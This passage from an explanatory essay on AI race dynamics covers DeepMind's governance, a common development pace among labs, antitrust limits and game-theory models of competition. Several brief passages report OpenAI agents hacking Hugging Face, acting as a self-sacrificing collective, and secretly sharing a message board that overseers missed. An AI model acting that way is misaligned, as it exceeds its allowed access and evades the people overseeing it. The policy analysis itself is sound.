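The founders then tried for something stronger, an independent legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for one for years, and that one option was a form that nonprofits use. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees that DeepMind planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company." Relations with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were tense around that time.

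Google ended the talks in 2021. That April, Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI group, and assigned the combined unit to develop products that could compete with ChatGPT.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai.

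Nothing public suggests that Google overruled a safety decision, and Hassabis may have wanted the change. He told employees that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical, and his new role includes AGI strategy. Google's flagship model was also months late, which is an ordinary reason to reorganize. Still, Hassabis, who planned to slow down at the end, no longer runs the work from day to day, and DeepMind, as a subsidiary without its own chief executive, is further from independence than it was in 2017.

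DeepMind's founders had their best chance to limit Google's control before the sale, when Google wanted the company and other buyers were interested, but they got only a promise of an oversight board. Afterward, the research kept getting more expensive, so they needed Google's money more each year, and Google had less and less reason to make concessions. OpenAI's board had far more formal power when it dismissed Altman, but it also failed to prevail once investors and nearly all employees sided with him.

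A defender of an international project can argue that the whole problem with DeepMind was that it had a single owner. Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a better model. Governments set up this consortium in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites. The United States started with about 61 percent of the votes but could not make major decisions without support from other members. An AI project with several paying members would at least be harder for one of them to take over. But a government that hosted the project's data centers could perhaps use the AI to do without the other members, which no Intelsat member could have done with a satellite network.

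### Those left outside

Even if a merged project is perfectly governed, anyone capable of building frontier AI who stays outside it will face one large developer where there used to be several. This is the situation that made Altman write to Musk in 2015. Even allies can respond by building their own, as Britain did with the atomic bomb after the United States shut it out.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could cancel the benefit. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, with μ at 1:

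- Three companies with enmity 0.5 have a 33 percent chance of disaster.
- If all three merge and nobody else enters, there is no race.
- If all three merge and the merger alarms an outsider into starting its own project, there are two teams. Should enmity rise to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Going from three developers to two can make things worse if the remaining two fear each other more. A merger of American companies under the US government might frighten China in this way.

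People could also leave a merged project to start a rival. On the day Google announced Hassabis's new role, it also lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He and several senior colleagues were starting Discovery Loop, a company that will try to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Nolan reports that Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. A merged project would employ hundreds of people with the skills to do the same, and investors have put billions into founders with no product. That is why Hausenloy and his co-authors combined their consortium with a ban on advanced AI development by anyone else. The ban makes the proposal as hard to enforce as any treaty on AI, but the consortium might soon have rivals without it.

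### Paying a rival to stay out

Outsiders might stay out of the race if the leader offered them enough in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard, the developer that is behind, gives up the most dangerous kind of research in exchange. They had states in mind, but much of the logic also applies to companies.

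In their model, two players build up knowledge over time. Research brings a small benefit at every step, but some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both players the first time someone uses them. The first player to reach transformative AI gets a large benefit, and the other suffers a loss. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen. In each period, a player can do research and also share what it knows.

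Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing nothing. The laggard also gets 10 from everyday uses of its own research. If the two race, each loses something to accidents, and loses more when the race is close. Each point of knowledge the leader shares reduces its advantage by one point.

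| Laggard's position | Its chance of winning a race | Accident cost to each side | Least it would accept to stay out | Most the leader would pay | Value of what the leader can share | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 2 | 13 | 7 | 60 | No |
| In between | 25% | 12 | 23 | 37 | 30 | Yes |
| Close behind | 45% | 20 | 35 | 65 | 5 | No |

In the middle row, the laggard expects to gain 25 from its chance of winning and 10 from everyday uses, and to lose 12 from accidents, so it would want at least 23 to stay out of the race. The leader would pay up to 37, because if the laggard stays out, the leader avoids a one-in-four chance of losing and its own share of the harm from accidents.

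A laggard far behind hardly threatens the leader, so the leader won't offer enough to make up for the everyday benefits the laggard would give up. When the laggard is close behind, the leader would gladly make a deal but has little to offer, because the laggard already knows nearly everything the leader knows and has a good chance of winning by itself.

If everyday research were worth nothing, the distant laggard would settle for 3 points and the leader would hand them over. Stafford and Trager also find in their full model that when small advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind.

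Paying the laggard cash to stop racing is hard without a way to enforce the deal. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard could never catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A court could enforce a contract between two companies, but not one between the United States and China.

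Shared knowledge solves this because it keeps the laggard close behind the leader. The leader knows that if it stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again. The bargain lasts only while that threat is real, so the laggard has to keep its researchers and computers. Unlike a merger, this arrangement leaves a second party that could still build powerful AI and so acts as a check on the first. This means the leader can never relax completely, but it also weakens the objection about sole control, which has more force against a single project.

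In the model, neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. The laggard also receives discoveries that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't repeat the leader's accidents. Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances explain part of that, and some scholars worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

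The leading AI companies seem to be poor candidates for this bargain. They overtake one another within weeks, so the gap between them is probably too small. There are also three of them, while the model has two players, and a deal between the first and second would leave the third racing. A developer some months behind, as several Chinese ones are, fits better. But the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China in order to keep it behind, and a bargain would mean deliberately helping it keep up.

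Beneficial and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A power reactor is a different machine from a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. A discovery that makes a model better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing weapons or improving itself, so the leading developer may have little to share that is both valuable and safe.

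## The case for a common pace among several developers

A common pace would require the leading AI companies to give up much less than a merger would. Each would stay independent and keep its own discoveries, but none could pull ahead by skipping safety work. Supporters think this addresses both the fear of one dominant developer and the fear of a faster race, because several developers would remain to check one another and none would have to hurry.

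In the two-company example, a rule forcing both companies to be careful would leave each better off and remove the risk of disaster. A regulator setting the pace could also weigh the whole danger, whereas each company counts only its own share.

### From a petition to a delayed training run

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

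The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

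In September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had acted like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

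A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he thought, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now an extra year or two of work on making AI act as intended could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can verify what it is doing.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
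3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed that weekend that the industry had to pace the frontier, and he promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Karpf notes that Musk also responded favorably. Pachocki had already said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

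Six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The Accord provides for audits, which resemble Amodei's first step, but it sets no limit on the pace of development. Audits can show how fast a company is moving without giving anyone the power to slow it down.

On November 30, Amodei outlined principles for a federal law that would provide that power. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and officials could block releases, internal use and training runs. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company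 from lawsuits over harm.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of such measures. The table gives the median delays from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
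|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, for the whole US industry | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same modeling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic loses little time because its researchers keep working while the training run waits. Its voluntary steps are better evidence of a willingness to slow down than of an actual slowdown.

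A binding limit would need an act of Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law, that would all let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common pace, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves its chances, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

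### Whether rivals would keep to it

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all spoken in favor of slowing down together, but each would be tempted to cheat or suspect the others of cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking companies would still hold back without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Meanwhile, safety research and public institutions improve, so the *safety threshold*, the level of capability that people can handle safely, rises at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than a full race. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company goes above it, both face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster might permanently end both companies' profits. A pause does not remove the hazard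 at once, because an AI that is already too capable stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

A company's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Suppose that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent a year, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same no matter how far the leader is above the threshold. The companies are *pacing* when they move up together with the threshold.

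If both developers race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both pace. Racing together is therefore better for them than pacing together only if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which here is 5 percent a year.

Suppose one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold's speed, it can keep both companies safe until the rival catches up. It gives up half of the 20 percent growth that racing would bring, and the rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which here is 10 percent a year.

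The table shows what each company's future profits are worth, in years of current profit, if it discounts the future at 15 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Does a leader gain by slowing alone? | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | No | Racing only |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | No | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Yes | Pacing only |

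At 7 percent the companies are in a stag hunt. Both prefer to pace, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to make it race.

Companies can hold each other to a common pace by threatening to race forever if one of them speeds up. This requires no contract or regulator, as long as they can see what their rivals are doing. But the threat works only when keeping the pace is worth more to the companies than racing, and they count only their own profits. At a 3 percent annual risk of disaster they still race, even though a disaster becomes more likely than not within about 23 years. The public would surely want them to slow down well before that. A legal limit is most useful in this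 range, where the risk is far too high for everyone else but not high enough to make the companies slow down.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, because developers gain less by exceeding it. At a hazard of 7 percent, only pacing would then be stable. But in a version of the model where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however close safety progress comes to full speed.

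Companies that put off an agreement could reach a point where none of them wants one. When they are slightly above the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, the wait is so long and dangerous that they would rather profit from racing while they can. Nobody has measured the threshold, but Pachocki's warning in September suggests he thinks the leaders are close to it.

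The model has only two companies, while at least three lead in AI. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* offers some reassurance, because its argument extends to any number of companies. When companies can see one another's decisions perfectly, they push the frontier to a definite limit and then stop. Each one knows that if it stops there, the others will see it and stop as well.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

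AI companies can't see one another's capabilities very well. Anthropic had its Mythos models for about four months before releasing them generally. During that time, a rival that judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated it.

Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag, *L*, to their model. A company that secretly breaks the pace can race for that long before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing the same day. A company therefore gains more by cheating the longer it can hide its progress.

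With the growth rates in the table, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

- about 5 months if the hazard is 5.2 percent a year
- about 2 years if it is 6 percent
- about 4.7 years if it is 7 percent

Above 10 percent, pacing holds however long the lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger. Below 5 percent, pacing fails even with complete openness. Profits change much faster in AI than in this example, so pacing would work only with shorter lags, or not at all.

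This is an argument for starting with embedded evaluators, as Amodei did. An evaluator who can see unreleased models shortens or removes the lag, so a company that cheats faces an immediate response. But that works only if the evaluator's findings reach rivals or a regulator, not just the company.

A handful of outside evaluators might also fail to notice a hidden training run, given what OpenAI missed in its own models. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

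Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares evaluators, are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. In the model, the penalty for cheating is a return to racing, which is a terrible one because it punishes the company that kept its word along with the cheater and exposes the public to the disaster that the pace was meant to prevent. A government could instead fine the cheater or shut down its training run, and leave everyone else at the agreed speed.

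More openness can backfire at first. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If a company will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof before it stops is less risky. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster information can therefore lead both to wait when they would otherwise have stopped at once. With very fast detection, both stop at once again. A promise to slow down "if the others do" carries the same risk, because each company can make it sincerely and then wait for another to go first.

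### The antitrust problem

US law makes it risky for companies even to discuss slowing down together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to sell less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised that June. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of an investigation could deter much milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing. That fear became more concrete in September, when consumers sued four AI companies.

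A good motive may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason to doubt that courts can weigh safety against lost competition at all. The argument for a common pace in AI closely resembles the society's, since it also rests on the idea that competition makes companies careless.

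Most of the experts opposed an exemption for AI. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance as the remedy. Under an existing procedure, companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a *business review letter* whether it intends to challenge the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can give similar advisory opinions. Another expert suggested a standard-setting organization. These options would suit shared tests or common rules for reporting incidents. They are less suited to an agreement to slow down, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop private parties from suing.

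Another contributor thought the developers had already proved that they could not be relied on for safety, and favored regulation in advance. Regulation would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal speed limit has not made a deal with its competitors. The companies could also try to coordinate their pace without an agreement, each watching the others and responding, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Antitrust law is generally more tolerant of independent reactions than of agreements, but executives who announce that they will slow down if their rivals do come close to proposing an agreement.

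### Whether a speed limit protects the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who rarely agree about technology companies, among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a scheme in which makers of new drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generic reaches the market. Tests and audits do take a larger share of a small company's money than of Anthropic's.

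Amodei replies that limits on the leaders help challengers. Lawfare notes that he has also argued for years that lawmakers should exempt smaller companies behind the frontier. Both he and his critics could be right, because a rule's effect depends on what it limits. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 100, 90 and 60 points, and each could add 20 points a year at full speed. The table shows their capabilities after two years.

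| Company | Today | No rule | Growth limit of 10 points a year | Ceiling of 110 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140 | 120 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

With the growth limit, the developers keep their relative positions. C is still 40 points behind A and has no legal way to catch up, which is what the critics fear. With the ceiling, B catches up with A and C nearly does, as Amodei expects.

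Several current proposals work more like ceilings. Pachocki's common limits would stop each company at a certain capability until it had passed a safety milestone. Amodei's waiting period covers frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would slow the leader most. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level arrives, which also describes a ceiling that rises over time.

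Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), suggested an extreme version in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't favor a slowdown himself, but he argued that anyone who does should restrain the leader, because the frontier would then by definition not advance and no company would build up a dangerous lead.

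The frontier would probably still advance. The second company could use the leader's model to build a better one and take first place. It would then have to stop using its own best model, but the former leader could use that model to retake the lead. Howard's rule would prevent any company from leading permanently, but it wouldn't do much to slow the group.

Ceilings also produce more developers at the top. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation includes a period when the leader holds back while its rival races to catch up, and then the two move together. People who fear a dictator should welcome that, because the founders of OpenAI said they wanted several equal developers.

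People who fear an accident have more reason to worry about a common pace, since it would leave the companies level if the agreement collapsed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when rivals know the leader's capability, the leader cuts safety as its lead shrinks. A leader that gives up its lead to keep a common pace also loses the ability to stop alone if it sees something alarming.

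An agreement among more companies is also easier to break. If each company has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word in a given year, and one defection restarts the race, the agreement has an 86 percent chance of surviving the year with three companies, 74 percent with six and 60 percent with ten. These figures assume that the companies decide independently, but adding companies would probably lower the odds even if they didn't. Regulators could keep the number down by licensing only a few frontier developers, but that would favor incumbents, as critics say. If any company may develop up to the ceiling, enforcement needs to be strong from the beginning, because companies have more reason to cheat as they catch up with one another.

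### Developers who do not sign

A voluntary pace binds only the companies that accept it. If company C in the table ignored the ceiling of 110, it would pass the other two after two and a half years. The slower the signatories go, the better the prospects of anyone outside the agreement, so an agreement meant to slow the race could draw new founders and investors into it. A federal law would cover American newcomers as well as the current leaders.

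A common pace would be much harder to extend to open-weight models. Axios reports that they are closing the gap with the leaders and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Willison). *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) says that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open models.

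The largest gap in any American agreement is that it would not bind China. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips to restrain China. He also wants talks with China and has praised the White House for setting up a hotline to report AI incidents. But he rejects a pause because he thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

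Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, disagrees about how much time is needed. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the slowdown matters. Suppose American companies could reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at full speed, and Chinese companies are 8 months behind. At full speed, the Chinese companies would get there in 32 months, so the Americans could take at most 8 extra months without losing their lead. If chip controls cut Chinese progress by a fifth, the Chinese companies would need 40 months, giving the Americans 16 extra months, about the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Even if the controls halved Chinese progress, the Americans would have only 40 extra months, less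 than Lifland thinks is necessary.

Lifland and his colleagues would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

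Whether that opening move makes sense depends on how China would respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. At an intermediate hazard, a leader that slows down does well if its rival is also willing to slow down and badly if the rival races regardless. A pause would help the United States find out which kind of rival it has, provided that it could resume before it lost its lead. Resuming in time would require good information about Chinese laboratories, where no American evaluators work.

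Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals, one from the AI Futures Project, for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers instead of relying on trust. Such a threat could deter a country that refuses inspectors. But each side would have to know where the other's data centers are and what runs in them, and a mistake about either could start a conflict when neither country was racing.

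## Whether another competitor makes every developer less careful

The five positions depend on different guesses about how one more competitor affects the others. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes everyone less careful. Economists who have since built other models mostly agree that a second developer can make the first less careful, but they disagree about whether a third or fourth has the same effect. That disagreement matters more now that at least three companies lead.

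### Why a newcomer joins

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) explains why a market can attract too many firms. A newcomer considers only its own profit, and part of that profit comes from business it takes from existing firms. Society gains nothing from that part. So if a newcomer causes existing firms to produce less, entering the market is worth more to the newcomer than to society.

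Suppose one company will win a prize worth 100, joining the race costs 20, and extra companies make the prize neither larger nor earlier. A lone company would make 80. A second joins because an even chance at the prize is worth 50, which leaves 30 after costs. Companies keep joining until there are five, when each has a one-in-five chance that just covers its costs. Together they spend 100 on a prize that one company could have won for 20.

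Patent races waste less than this, because extra firms usually make the invention arrive sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled firms that pay for their research up front. Each invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner on average. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed instead that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals. AI developers do some of both, since they commit to data centers years ahead but pay for staff and electricity as they go. So even leaving safety aside, theory does not settle whether more rivals make each company hurry.

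In most industries, a faster race is not a major concern. Gilbert's review of the economics of competition and innovation cites evidence that society gains more from research than the firms paying for it do. That is a reason to welcome extra research, but a much weaker one if the extra speed also makes a catastrophe more likely.

Free entry can also attract too few firms. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, found that this happens when a newcomer leads the existing firms to produce more. A careful newcomer whose safety methods help its rivals would be a loose parallel, because it would create benefits it could not charge for.

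Economists can sometimes measure how much business a new competitor takes from existing ones. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used advertising prices, station counts and listening figures from 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate how much of a new station's audience came from other stations. An AI study would also have to assign a monetary value to the added danger.

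The number of developers probably won't grow without limit. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race. The effect of going from two developers to three or four therefore matters much more in practice than the effect of going from ten to twenty.

### Racing for something not worth having

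Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share that pool, each puts a larger part of its share into speed and a smaller part into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is at or below a critical level. Above that level, the danger makes the expected value of achieving AGI negative, yet the firms keep racing.

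For example, suppose that succeeding safely is worth 100 to the winner and that a catastrophe costs every company 150, including any that dropped out. Winning is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 40 percent. Suppose this chance is 30 percent with two companies racing, 38 percent with three and 45 percent with four. The critical number is three, because with four even a company that was certain to win would prefer that nobody built AGI.

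But none of the four will leave. A company that stays has a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected result of −53.75. If it leaves, the other three still have a 38 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its expected result falls to −57. All four would be better off if they stopped together, because each would then get zero.

The effects of chip and funding policies also depend on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small field, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of those resources into safety, but in a crowded field it makes AGI more dangerous. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue both safety and new capability. If the field is already small, restricting chips without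 reducing the number of companies could make AGI less safe.

The case for consolidation is strongest if the pool of resources is fixed. Chipmakers can produce only so many advanced chips in a year, so most of the chips a newcomer buys would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Over several years, though, a newcomer may also enlarge the pool if its investors pay for factories and data centers that nobody would otherwise have built.

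In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a similarly bleak result for just two players deciding when to release AGI. In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance that a release causes ruin, *D* each player's loss from ruin, *V* the value of being first, *S* what the second player gets, and *I* the cost of releasing.

1. A player that releases first expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I*.
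2. A player whose rival releases first expects (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*.
3. The difference is (1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*) − *I*, so *D* has dropped out.

If *q* is 50 percent, *V* is 100, *S* is zero and *I* is 10, releasing first is better by 40, whether each player would lose 200 or 2,000 from ruin. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players release despite expecting a loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because players still release when the greater loss makes the expected value negative. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since the prize for being first would remain.

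This result depends on each player assuming that the other will release. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in their game choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's game starts with the race already under way.

The cancellation also requires *q* to be the same whichever company releases. If a company puts the risk at 20 percent for its own system and 50 percent for its rival's, *D* stays in the calculation. Going first is better by 130 if ruin is set at 200, and by 670 if it is set at 2,000. A larger danger therefore makes this company more eager to win. The founder of a careful newcomer might reason this way, rightly or wrongly.

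Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Liability would make an unsafe release more expensive, but the liability would have to be twice what one player would lose from ruin, far more than a company could pay. Sharing the prize is more practical. In the 50 percent example, a rule giving the loser 40 percent of the prize would remove the whole advantage of going first.

### When a third rival adds no pressure

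Mattias Polborn reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), published a year before the AGI model he wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. He found that having two rivals can be worse than having any other number.

Each developer in this model decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the system stronger but might push it past an unknown limit beyond which it destroys everyone. All the systems share the same limit, so the danger depends on the least restrained one. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival therefore weakens its system without protecting anybody, and in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of freedom.

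In this model, the developer that most wants to win determines how high that level can go. A careful newcomer can't stay more careful than its rivals, and a newcomer that wants to win more than anyone else does makes the race more dangerous.

If the developers are alike, the effect of adding another comes from one trade-off. Let *N* be the number of developers and *p* the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, with both value and harm measured against surviving but losing the race. Suppose a system's chance of winning is proportional to its strength.

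1. Making its system 1 percent stronger raises a developer's chance of winning by about (*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. That is 0.25 points with two developers and 0.16 with five.
2. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1, plus its expected winnings of *p*/*N*.
3. Dividing the gain by the loss gives (*N* − 1)*p*/(*N*(*N* + *p*)). This is the percentage cut in everyone's chance of survival that a developer will accept for a system 1 percent stronger.

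The table shows this pressure for different values of *p*.

| Value of winning, *p* | 2 developers | 3 developers | 4 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.533 |

Polborn's example assumes that the danger rises in proportion to the freedom developers allow. Going from two developers to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 9 to 7 percent when *p* = 0.5, but raises it from 29 to 35 percent when *p* = 10.

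When *p* is small, more rivals reduce the pressure because a slightly stronger system is less likely to decide a crowded contest, while death is just as bad however many others die. When *p* is large, the dominant effect is that each developer in a crowded field expects to gain less, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe.

The algebra in Polborn's proof shows that a third developer adds pressure only if *p* is above 1, a fourth only if it is above 5, and a fifth only if it is above 11.

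Polborn thinks *p* is below 1 for nearly everyone. At *p* = 1, a person would be willing to take a fifty-fifty gamble between winning and catastrophe rather than survive without winning, and most people would refuse. He quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic bomb. That view would put *p* at zero, though Compton later agreed to go ahead at a calculated risk of just under three in a million.

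The founders of counterweights may be exceptions, because they think losing is terrible. In Armstrong and colleagues' scoring, *p* equals *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, so *p* is 1 at enmity 0.5 and 9 at enmity 0.9. At 0.9, a third and a fourth developer both add pressure. At enmity 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, every additional developer adds pressure. Polborn's reassuring result therefore fails when developers strongly fear one another's control, which is also when someone is most likely to found a counterweight.

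Even a small *p* does not guarantee safety. Two developers can accept a large risk of catastrophe for a prize they value at a tenth of the harm from one, if a slightly stronger system is nearly certain to win. In one of Polborn's examples, a system 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins about 95 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent.

### How much danger each company adds

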